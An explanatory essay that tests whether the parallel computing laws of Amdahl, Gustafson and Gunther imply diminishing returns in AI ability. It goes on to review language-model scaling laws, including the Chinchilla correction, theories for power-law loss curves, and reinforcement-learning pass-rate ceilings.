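# Do Neural Networks Meet the Diminishing Returns That Parallel Computing Laws Predict?

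## Parallel speedup laws and the argument that applies them to neural networks

Amdahl's law is a formula for how much faster a job runs when several processors share it. Almost every job has some part that must run in sequence, and that part takes as long on a thousand processors as it does on one. So each added processor saves less time than the one before, and the total speedup has a limit.

Neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems, train and run on machines with many thousands of processors. Some people have concluded from this and Amdahl's law that AI itself must level off as companies buy more hardware. That conclusion needs further assumptions, because Amdahl's law is about how long a computation takes, not how well the resulting network performs. Judging which assumptions hold requires a little detail about what these networks compute.

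### Training and running a network

A neural network is essentially a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network transforms these lists and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

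Training means finding good values for the parameters. The training software runs the network on a batch of text and compares the network's probabilities with the tokens that came next. It then computes the loss, a single number that is low when the network gave the right tokens high probabilities. Next, it uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. The software then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. This process is called a gradient step, and a training run repeats it many thousands of times on new batches.

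Inference, or running a trained network, does not change its parameters. The network computes probabilities for the next token from the user's prompt, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

In both cases nearly all the arithmetic is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer keeps its parameters in a few such tables and multiplies the tokens' lists by them. *How to Scale Your Model*, a textbook from Google DeepMind, has a diagram showing every matrix multiplication in a transformer layer, the building block of current language models. To get one entry of a product, a chip multiplies a row of one table by a column of the other, number by number, and adds the results. No entry depends on any other, so a thousand chips can each compute a thousandth of the product at the same time. Chips can also divide the batch,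 each processing different pieces of text, and pool their gradients at the end of the step.

The total amount of arithmetic, or compute, is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a network takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Training takes about three times as much, because it also computes the gradient, which requires roughly twice as much arithmetic as the prediction. This total does not depend on how many chips share the work.

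Some operations, however, must run in sequence no matter how many chips are used. Each gradient step starts from the parameters produced by the previous step, and each layer takes the output of the layer below it as input. When a language model writes a sentence, it generates each token from the earlier ones.

### Amdahl's law: the job stays the same

The law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who in the 1960s defended single fast processors against proposals to link many together. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went to what he called data management housekeeping, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Because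 the housekeeping appeared to be sequential, it alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. The paper contains no equation, and others wrote the formula down later, as Hamann and Reina (2020) note in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let the job take one unit of time on one processor. Call P the share of that time that goes to work the processors can divide, so that 1 − P is the serial fraction. With N processors the divisible part takes P/N, and the serial part still takes 1 − P. Speedup is the one-processor time divided by the N-processor time:

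S = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

As N grows, P/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − P). If 99% of the job is divisible, 100 processors give a speedup of about 50, because the serial 1% takes about as long as the other 99% split across the processors. With 10,000 processors the speedup is about 99, and it can never exceed 100. Using 10,000 processors instead of 100 therefore cuts the running time only by about half.

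The same reasoning applies to any improvement to one part of a job, and work on neural networks uses it this way. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) breaks down the running time of training BERT, an early transformer from Google. Tensor contractions, a family of operations that includes matrix multiplication, made up over 99% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Chips had become so fast at these operations that 37% of the time went to other operations limited by memory traffic. By Amdahl's reasoning, even infinitely fast contractions would have made training only about 2.6 times as fast (one divided by 0.39).

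That 39% limits the speedup from faster multiplication, but it is not BERT's serial fraction, and we can learn little from it about the speedup from adding chips. The memory-bound operations hold up a single chip because its memory cannot deliver numbers fast enough. A second chip has its own memory, so it can take over some of the batch, including the slow operations.

### Gustafson's law: the job grows with the machine

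For two decades, Amdahl's argument was the standard reason for doubting machines with very many processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) then reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to refute it. Three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% had run there on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula allows speedups of at most roughly 110 to 200 for those shares, but Gustafson reported 1,021 for beam stress, 1,020 for surface waves, and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow.

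The work won the Gordon Bell Award and the Karp Prize, according to an editor's note at the head of *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* by Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988). Within days, major newspapers were running stories about it. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a technical report from May 1988, says the coverage suggested that the experiment had disproved a basic law of computing.

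It had not, and Gustafson's own explanation shows why. He argued that outside academic research, hardly anyone runs a problem of fixed size on ever larger machines. Someone simulating a beam who gets a bigger computer uses a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. So Gustafson held the running time constant and let the problem grow.

Let the job take one unit of time on the N-processor machine, and call P′ the share of *that* time in which the processors work in parallel. A single processor would have to do all the divisible work alone, which would take it P′N, and the serial part would still take 1 − P′. The speedup is therefore

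S = (1 − P′) + P′N

Gustafson credited this formula to his Sandia colleague E. Barsis. If the serial part takes 1% of the time on the parallel machine, 100 processors give a speedup of 99 and 10,000 give 9,900, and the speedup keeps rising as processors are added. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), a column in a trade publication, says this reverses the law by calculating how much *slower* one processor would be on the enlarged problem. Nobody carries out that slow run, and Gustafson's diagram labels it hypothetical.

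The formula assumes that the serial part does not grow with the problem. In the Sandia programs, the serial part consisted of things like loading the program and reading and writing data, which took roughly the same time for a large problem as for a small one. The parallel part grew almost exactly 1,024-fold.

Engineers call adding processors to a job of fixed size strong scaling, and enlarging the job along with the machine weak scaling. NVIDIA's *CUDA C Best Practices Guide* and Mississippi State University's course notes, *Parallel Computing Theory*, both pair strong scaling with Amdahl's law and weak scaling with Gustafson's. Both kinds of scaling occur with neural networks. The JAX textbook's central question concerns strong scaling: given a model of some size and a number of chips, how should an engineer split the work so that the chips stay useful? A company that orders a larger cluster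 to train a larger model has a weak-scaling problem.

### The two formulas agree about any given run

P and P′ are different quantities, and much of the argument between 1967 and the 1990s came from treating them as the same. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, works through a case with ten processors in which 60% of the elapsed time is serial. With 60% as the serial share, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6 and Gustafson's gives 4.6. If the run lasts ten seconds, six of them are serial, and one processor would need those six seconds plus forty for the work that the ten processors shared, or 46 in all. The serial share of the one-processor time is therefore 6/46, or 13%, and with 13% Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

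In general, a serial share of 1 − P′ on the parallel machine becomes a serial fraction of

1 − P = (1 − P′) / ((1 − P′) + P′N)

on one processor. Substituting this into Amdahl's formula produces Gustafson's exactly. Shi converted the Sandia figures in this way and found serial fractions of 0.0004% to 0.0008%, from which Amdahl's law predicts speedups of 1,020 and 1,016. The law had survived. What the experiment did overturn was the belief that useful programs must have a serial fraction of several percent or more.

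The choice between the formulas matters when predicting the speedup on a larger machine. Imagine a training run with one day of sequential work and 9,900 processor-days of work that can be divided among chips. It would take 9,901 days on one processor and 100 days on 100 processors, including the sequential day. Both formulas give a speedup of about 99. Their predictions differ if the owner then buys 10,000 processors.

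If the owner repeats the same run, it takes 1.99 days, a speedup of about 4,975. The serial day now makes up half of the elapsed time, up from 1%, so adding more processors can at best halve the time again. If the owner instead enlarges the run to fill 100 days, the machine completes 990,000 processor-days of divisible work. The speedup is then 9,900, and the new network receives a hundred times the training compute of the old one.

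The serial part may also grow with the job. If making the run a hundred times larger lengthens its serial part from one day to 100, the 10,000 processors need 199 days, and the speedup is 4,975, the same as for the original job. Weak scaling therefore doesn't necessarily escape Amdahl's bound. For a neural network, much depends on how the job grows. Larger batches of text or wider matrices mostly add work that chips can do in parallel, while more gradient steps or more layers lengthen the chain of operations that must wait for one another.

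Shi's second complaint, which applies to any attempt to derive a limit from these formulas, was that a program's serial fraction is hard to determine in practice. A fraction based on running time includes communication, memory access and every other delay. Counting instructions leaves those delays out, and the predicted speedup may never match a real one. Both formulas also assume that the parallel program performs the same total number of steps as the serial program. Some sorting methods do less total work once the list is split, and then show speedups greater than the number of processors. A parallel program can also do more total work than the serial one in order to finish sooner. Shi advised comparing times instead of using percentages.

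### Gunther's law: coordination can make a job slower

Amdahl's formula ignores coordination overhead, so in it an extra processor never reduces performance. Amdahl knew that real machines fall short of this ideal. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes try to use the same part of the memory at the same time.

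Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds a term for this. His universal scalability law uses σ for the serial fraction and a second number, κ, for the cost of keeping processors consistent with one another. With N processors, each has N − 1 others with which it may have to exchange data. Measured against the one-processor time, the running time becomes

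T = σ + (1 − σ)/N + κ(N − 1)

and the speedup, one divided by T, is

S = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

When κ is zero, this is Amdahl's law. With any positive κ, the running time has one term that falls as N grows and one that rises. The running time is shortest at N = √((1 − σ)/κ), and every processor added beyond that point makes the job slower. Gunther compares the effect to Brooks's law, according to which adding people to a late software project makes it later.

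The table compares the three laws for a serial share of 1% and an illustrative κ of one millionth. For Gustafson's law, the 1% is a share of the time on the parallel machine.

| Processors | Amdahl: fixed job | Gustafson: growing job | Gunther: fixed job, coordination cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,900 | 50 |

An overhead κ of one part in a million is unnoticeable at 100 processors but halves the speedup at 10,000. This should worry anyone who extrapolates from a small machine to a large one, because κ would barely show up in measurements on the small machine.

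Gunther derives all three laws from a standard queueing model in which one repairman looks after a group of machines. The machines represent processors, and the repairman represents the link between them. If each processor computes for 99 milliseconds and then needs the link for one millisecond, σ is 1%. In this model, Amdahl's law describes the worst case, in which all the processors request the link at once and must queue. Staggering the requests would give a greater speedup than the law predicts. So part of a so-called serial fraction may result from scheduling, and an engineer can reduce that part without changing the algorithm.

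Hamann and Reina point out that Gunther's derivation of the coordination term assumes a repair time that grows with the queue, and so assumes the quadratic overhead that it then derives. The quadratic form suits systems in which every unit deals with every other unit, or with a constant fraction of them. Chips that exchange data with only a few neighbours need not incur this overhead. Hamann and Reina also describe how speedup can exceed the number of processors when a fixed job is spread over enough of them that their combined fast memory holds all of its data. Gunther's formula can fit such cases only with a negative σ, which no longer makes sense as a serial fraction. The law is best treated as a curve to fit to measurements on a particular machine, and it does not predict in advance where a training cluster's speedup will peak.

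### From speedup to ability

The argument that applies these laws to AI seldom appears in full. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training and running neural networks is parallel computation.
2. Every parallel computation has a serial part, so adding processors can speed it up only to a limit.
3. How able a network is depends on the speedup that its builders obtain.
4. Therefore the ability of networks levels off as their builders add processors.

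Nobody disputes that training and running networks is parallel computation, but the limit on speedup in premise 2 assumes a fixed job. Some jobs in AI are fixed. When a user asks a model one question, no number of chips can make the wait shorter than the time the sequential operations take. The same limit applies to a laboratory that wants to repeat last year's training run in an afternoon. But the builders of a new model have normally bought a larger machine to do more work with it, and their speedup has a limit only if the serial part of the work grows along with the rest.

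Premise 3 conflates training time with the quality of the trained network. In the imaginary training run above, training takes 100 days on 100 processors and two days on 10,000. Both runs perform the same gradient steps on the same text, so they produce the same parameters, apart from rounding differences. The second speedup is fifty times the first, but the networks are equally able. Even a hard ceiling on speedup would therefore not by itself limit ability.

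Nobody will wait 9,901 days for a network, so machine speed does limit which networks get built. A defender of the argument can therefore revise the premise to say that ability depends on how much compute the builders can complete in the time they are willing to wait. This is a reasonable claim, and it makes the laws relevant again, but their implications depend on how the job grows. If the serial part stays at one day, the compute that fits into 100 days rises almost in proportion to the number of processors. If the serial part grows in step with the job, no machine can finish a run more than 100 times as large as the original within 100 days, because the serial work alone would take longer than that. This bound depends on the structure of training, and the existence of a serial part is not enough to establish it.

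Even the repaired argument supports only a conclusion about compute. A conclusion about ability also requires knowing how the quality of a network's output depends on the compute that goes into it. Researchers have measured how loss falls as compute grows, and they typically fit a power law, in which each equal reduction in the reducible loss takes more compute than the last. These diminishing returns have a different cause from those in the parallel speedup laws. The fitted formulas contain neither a serial fraction nor a number of processors, and they would be the same if a single, impossibly fast chip did all the work. Diminishing returns also don't imply a ceiling, because an output can grow ever more slowly and still pass any given level.

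Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, builds this distinction into a model for chip designers. Lu replaces the parallel fraction with a "value-scalable" fraction, the share of a workload in which more compute still improves the result. In computer graphics, for example, rasterization, the classical method of drawing a scene, is highly parallel, but extra compute adds almost nothing to the picture once the resolution is fixed. Path tracing, which follows simulated rays of light, produces a more faithful image as the number of rays increases. Lu does not measure the value-scalable fraction of any AI system, calls it partly a design choice, and relies on published scaling laws to claim that it is large for AI workloads. The definition is still useful because it shows that a highly parallel computation may gain little in quality from more hardware.

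### The exchange under "Hyperbolic takeoff"

One short exchange shows how the objection from Amdahl's law tends to come up in discussions of AI. Ege Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff*, entered in an essay contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how fast events would move after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Erdil means AI that can substitute for human effort. Erdil expects them to move fast partly because an AGI could grow its capabilities "by manufacturing or otherwise acquiring new processors".

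A commenter on *Hyperbolic takeoff* quoted that passage and asked Erdil to explain why Amdahl's law does not apply. The commenter argued that one cannot speed up an arbitrary program just by adding processors, but also called machine learning "nearly the best case" for the law at present, since it is more or less all matrix multiplications and functions that act on one number at a time. This concession much weakens the objection, because a neural network is not an arbitrary program, and if its serial fraction is tiny, Amdahl's ceiling is very high.

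Erdil agreed that the law applies and said he had not meant that more processors can make programs faster indefinitely. He also made two other points.

Erdil's essay assumes that the output x of AI systems follows dx/dt = rx^(1+B), where B governs how sharply growth accelerates and r sets its pace. Erdil estimated r at about 3 for AI, against about 0.05 for human civilization, a figure he took from David Roodman's work on the history of world output. He remarked that this roughly sixtyfold gap is only one to two orders of magnitude, which suggested to him that there are obstacles to running models arbitrarily fast.

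Erdil's estimate of r is weak evidence about parallel computing. He derived it by comparing a rise in AI software revenue, from about $50 billion in 2021 to $60 billion in 2022, with roughly $100 billion of investment. He conceded elsewhere in the thread that these figures cover very general notions of AI. A modest r could equally reflect serial bottlenecks in programs or the time companies take to buy software.

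Erdil's other point, that engineers can change the architecture, was better. Recurrent networks, the earlier design for language, process a text one token after another. The field largely replaced them with transformers, which process all the tokens of a training text at once. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for a fixed program based on its serial fraction, so a program that serves the same purpose with a different serial fraction has a different maximum. But the less sequential design must do the job as well as the one it replaces. Erdil did not discuss this condition, and whether it holds for every kind of problem is an open question.

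Both writers discussed speed, although the sentence in dispute was about capabilities. The essay again substitutes speed for capabilities in its next paragraph, where Erdil observes that no amount of money could run the mathematician Terence Tao's brain twice as fast, while a billion dollars of compute would speed up any current deep learning system enormously. A system that runs twice as fast reaches the same answers, only sooner. Erdil could also have given Gustafson's reply, which neither he nor the commenter mentioned, that an AGI with a hundred times the processors can train a larger successor instead of running its old program a hundred times faster. Only measurements of trained networks can indicate how much better that successor would be.

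## Scaling laws: how error falls as compute grows

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that describes how a network's loss falls as parameters, training text or compute increase. Laboratories fit these formulas to small runs and use them to predict the loss of a run they can afford only once. The fitted curves flatten as compute grows, much as Amdahl's speedup curve flattens as a machine gains processors, though not necessarily for the same reason.

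The loss in these formulas is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. It is measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the network typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1 nat means about 37%.

### The first law for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With plenty of text, the loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters to the power −0.076. With a large model and limited text, it fell as the number of tokens to the power −0.095. With the best model size for each compute budget C, the loss followed

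L ∝ C^−0.050

over eight orders of magnitude. Doubling the compute lowers such a loss by about 3.4%, and the next doubling lowers what remains by another 3.4%. Kaplan and colleagues themselves called these diminishing returns. They saw no sign that the trend was ending, but they wrote that it must level off at some point because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The formulas in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" conflict when extended far enough. The paper's recipe for using compute efficiently adds so little text as compute grows that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the loss predicted from the amount of text. The two predictions cross at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP and 1.7 nats, although the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The paper conjectures that a transformer at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in its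 text. Within two years of the paper, DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with about two-thirds of that compute.

### The Chinchilla law and its correction

DeepMind then published a formula with an explicit floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

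Here N is the number of parameters (not processors, as in the speedup laws) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because a sentence beginning "She was born in" can continue in many ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss.

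The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Chinchilla Scaling* without access to the original data. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot on a scatter plot in the original paper, and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs, of which they excluded five outliers. The published formula fitted the other 240 poorly, and its confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

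Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to two mistakes. The fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The last column below gives the compute exponent implied by each set of constants.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Exponent on compute |
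|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.154 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | 0.178 |

The correction hardly changes the predicted loss of a model inside the measured range, but it does change the estimated distance to the floor. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the published constants give a reducible loss of 0.25 nats and the corrected ones give 0.16. A mistake in the fitting software therefore changed the estimate of how much improvement remains by more than a third. No one has observed the floor directly, and its estimated value depends on the formula used to extrapolate to it.

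According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the formula is still the basis for how people apply scaling laws to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some of its extrapolations have been accurate. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that a law fitted to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP predicted the losses of five later models to within one percent, the largest of which used 113 times as much compute.

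Other results are less reassuring. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula. In predicting runs far from those used for fitting, it did about as well as Chinchilla in one test and had about a sixth of the error in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises treating any such law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between regimes.

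### Compute-optimal training

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a fixed compute budget fixes the product of N and D. A laboratory can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Compute-optimal training means choosing the pair with the lowest loss. At that point, shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens gains as much on one term as it loses on the other. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these back into the formula gives a law in compute alone:

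L = E + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α+β)

where K is another constant. If α and β are both 1/3, then κ is 1/6, which is close to what the corrected constants give.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. At Gopher's compute budget, the corrected formula gives an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to their choice.

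Several details of the 2020 experiments explain the disagreement, including their training schedule. Training software usually shrinks its parameter updates over a run, on a schedule that should match the run's length. The 2020 runs all used one long schedule, and the analysis treated losses from partway through them as the results of shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that a short run with its own schedule would have done better, so this method made training on less text look worse than it was.

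The warm-up, an initial period in which the updates gradually grow, was also too long for small models. In the 2020 setup, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the Chinchilla ratio, a model with 50 million parameters needs only 1 billion tokens, so its optimal run would end before the warm-up did.

The 2020 analysis also left out embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a small part of a large model but can be most of a tiny one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) simulated runs from the Chinchilla formula, then analysed them as the 2020 paper had, with embeddings excluded and models of at most 1.58 billion parameters. The resulting exponent for model size was close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the formula's true exponent is about 0.5.

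*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) repeated the experiments with real models. The original setup reproduced an exponent of about 0.88, Kaplan's figure before an adjustment for batch size. Counting the last layer's compute lowered it to 0.70, and correcting the warm-up lowered it to 0.60. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how compute was counted and how the models were trained, which is a good reason to distrust any scaling exponent quoted without the procedure behind it.

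"Optimal" here refers only to the cost of training. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users has a reason to train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends.

### The cost of halving the loss

At an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates that halving the loss by adding parameters alone takes about 10,000 times as many. But halving the *reducible* loss takes only 2^6, or 64, times as much compute at an exponent of 1/6, and about 49 times as much at the corrected exponent of 0.178.

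The two figures differ so widely mainly because the 2020 law describes halving the whole loss, as though it could fall to zero, while the other describes halving only the reducible part. If part of the loss cannot fall, the total shrinks by a smaller percentage than the reducible part does, so a curve fitted to the total has a smaller exponent. For example, a model with a loss of 2.5 nats and a floor of 1.82 has a reducible loss of 0.68 nats, or 27% of the total. An exponent of 0.178 on that 27% is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.05 on the whole, which is close to Kaplan's. The two studies used different text and tokens, so the close match is partly luck, but the irreducible loss explains most of the gap between 0.05 and 1/6.

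The estimated floor also means that a million times the compute could not halve a loss of 2.5, because the result, 1.25, would be below that floor. The millionfold figure describes how steep the curve was in the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

The returns diminish sharply in absolute terms. At Gopher's compute, the corrected formula gives a reducible loss of 0.157 nats. The first tenfold increase in compute removes 0.053 nats of this, the second 0.035 and the third 0.023. Whether 0.023 nats is worth a tenfold increase in spending depends on what a model can do with the lower loss, which the formula does not predict.

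### Why this is not Amdahl's curve

Written as a running time, Amdahl's law has the same form as the scaling law, a constant plus a term that shrinks:

running time = (1 − P) + P / (number of processors)

loss = E + K / C^0.178

So the scaling law does resemble the parallel computing law, though its returns diminish, if anything, more sharply. The table shows how much of the shrinking term remains after an increase in processors or compute.

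| Increase | Amdahl: divisible time left | Scaling law: reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 66% |
| 100 times | 1% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 9% |

The loss curve approaches its floor much more slowly than Amdahl's curve, which soon gets so close that almost no improvement remains. Even after a millionfold increase in compute, the loss could still fall further.

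Amdahl's curve also describes the time taken by one fixed job, whereas each point on the scaling curve is a different training run that produced a different network. The horizontal axis counts the operations in that run, regardless of how many processors shared them. Kaplan and colleagues define C as the compute a run would need with batches far below the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few further gradient steps. Their law therefore describes the least parallel way of training. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

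The floors also have different origins. A faster processor or a less sequential program lowers Amdahl's floor, but no machine can lower E, which comes from the unpredictability of the text. Kaplan and colleagues suggested a thought experiment in which a string of random tokens is appended to every passage. The loss and its floor rise by a constant, because nobody can predict random tokens, but the serial fraction of the computation need not change.

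The exponents also depend on the data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 22 training runs on single-cell data and found a loss floor of 2.90 nats, with exponents of 0.81 for parameters and 0.57 for data. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about eight times the compute, compared with 49 times for text. Transformers in both fields run their layers and training steps in sequence, so the existence of a serial part cannot explain the difference.

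Amdahl's law can still affect the loss indirectly, by limiting how much compute a laboratory completes before its deadline. If waiting and coordination halve a cluster's useful output, the laboratory completes half the compute, and its reducible loss is 13% higher by the corrected formula, or about 0.02 nats at Gopher's scale. If there were a hard ceiling on the compute that fits into the available time, the loss could not fall below the formula's value for that amount of compute.

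### Lu's "logical compute"

Chien-Ping Lu, who also proposed the value-scalable fraction, has a name for the quantity on the horizontal axis. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls it logical compute: the work implied by training a standard version of the model, with every parameter active and the same numerical precision throughout. The energy that a run consumes is then

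energy = logical compute / efficiency

where efficiency covers everything between the power socket and the finished arithmetic. Lu divides it roughly into the chips, the number format, the model's architecture and the surrounding system. The system part includes scheduling, communication and utilization, the share of a machine's peak arithmetic rate that a computation achieves. Losses from imperfect parallelism therefore belong to efficiency, and the scaling law says nothing about them.

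Lu uses this separation to argue that progress requires efficiency to keep doubling, as it did in the chip industry under Moore's law. With a constant yearly energy budget and an illustrative exponent of 0.063, Lu's formula implies that ten years of further computing lowers the reducible loss by only 14% if efficiency never improves, and by 25% if it doubles every two years. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the reductions are much larger, at 35% and 55%.

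The separation is useful, but "requires" is too strong, because a laboratory can also buy more chips and electricity, as Lu acknowledges. The paper has no new measurements of how long that could continue. Implementation details can also affect more than efficiency. A better training recipe may reach the same loss with fewer operations, which changes the fitted law itself. Reducing numerical precision can change what the model learns as well as how efficiently the arithmetic runs.

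### Explanations for the power law

Theorists have proposed several reasons why loss should follow a power law. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a geometric one. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface, and the network has to learn a function on that surface from scattered examples. Halving the gaps between examples takes twice as many examples on a line, but 2^10, or 1,024, times as many on a ten-dimensional surface. Error that depends on the size of the gaps therefore falls as a power of the number of examples, and the power is small when the surface has many dimensions. A similar argument applies to parameters. This account covers cases where data are scarce and parameters plentiful, or the reverse.

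Another family of explanations starts from how often different facts and skills are needed in text. Suppose there are many of them, and the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). If a network learns the most common ones first, then after it has learned n, the combined frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If a network with twice the parameters can hold twice as many, reducible loss falls as a power of network size. Each new skill comes up less often than the last, even if it is no harder to learn. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes this general approach, in which power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss, as the mainstream view.

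Word frequencies follow a power law, known as Zipf's law, but much of the supporting theory concerns simpler methods such as linear regression, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how far it represents language models. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real test. They measured two properties of a text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the network receives more of the preceding text. From these alone, with no adjustable constants, they predicted the exponent for limited data. The predictions closely matched models trained on a set of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Predicting the exponents in advance is more convincing evidence than fitting a theory to them afterwards,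 although the test covered only two datasets.

*Neural Scaling Universality* defends a competing idea, that the exponents come from the mathematics of training and barely depend on the data. It attributes an exponent of 1/3 to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because the network has difficulty producing very confident predictions. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are near this value. Under this hypothesis, the single-cell case would have to belong to a different class, since its exponents are not near 1/3.

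In these explanations, the diminishing returns come from the geometry of the data, the rarity of what remains to be learned, or the difficulty of sharpening a prediction, and none of them uses a serial fraction.

### Reinforcement learning curves that level off

After pretraining, many laboratories train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and the training software makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off, but where it does so is an open question.

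Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (Rmax − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^b)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, Rmax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and b sets the steepness. In their longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely and put the ceiling at 64.5%. An ordinary power law fitted to the same half predicted an eventual 100%, which was clearly wrong.

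This is the best evidence so far of a measured ceiling in language model training. At high compute, the S-curve becomes a constant minus a power of compute, which is the shape of the Chinchilla law turned upside down. But the exponent in the long run was 1.7, so near the ceiling, 1.5 times the compute halves the remaining gap.

However, the formula applies to one model and one set of problems, and Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in several ways. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer reasoning and larger batches, which give the chips more work in parallel, also raised it. A much larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. A ceiling that rises with model size and batch size is hard to attribute to a serial fraction. *Predictable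 GRPO* (2026), a theoretical study of a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, derives the plateau as a fixed point of the training process, a state that further training does not change.

Work from 2026 disputes how reliably anyone can estimate these ceilings. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that an S-curve fit is not very informative unless the run reaches the plateau, and instead uses a straight line on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both the S-curve and the straight line, and each accounted for over 99% of the variation on average. Data from ordinary training runs therefore cannot show which is right, although the straight line must eventually fail because it would predict a pass rate above 100%.

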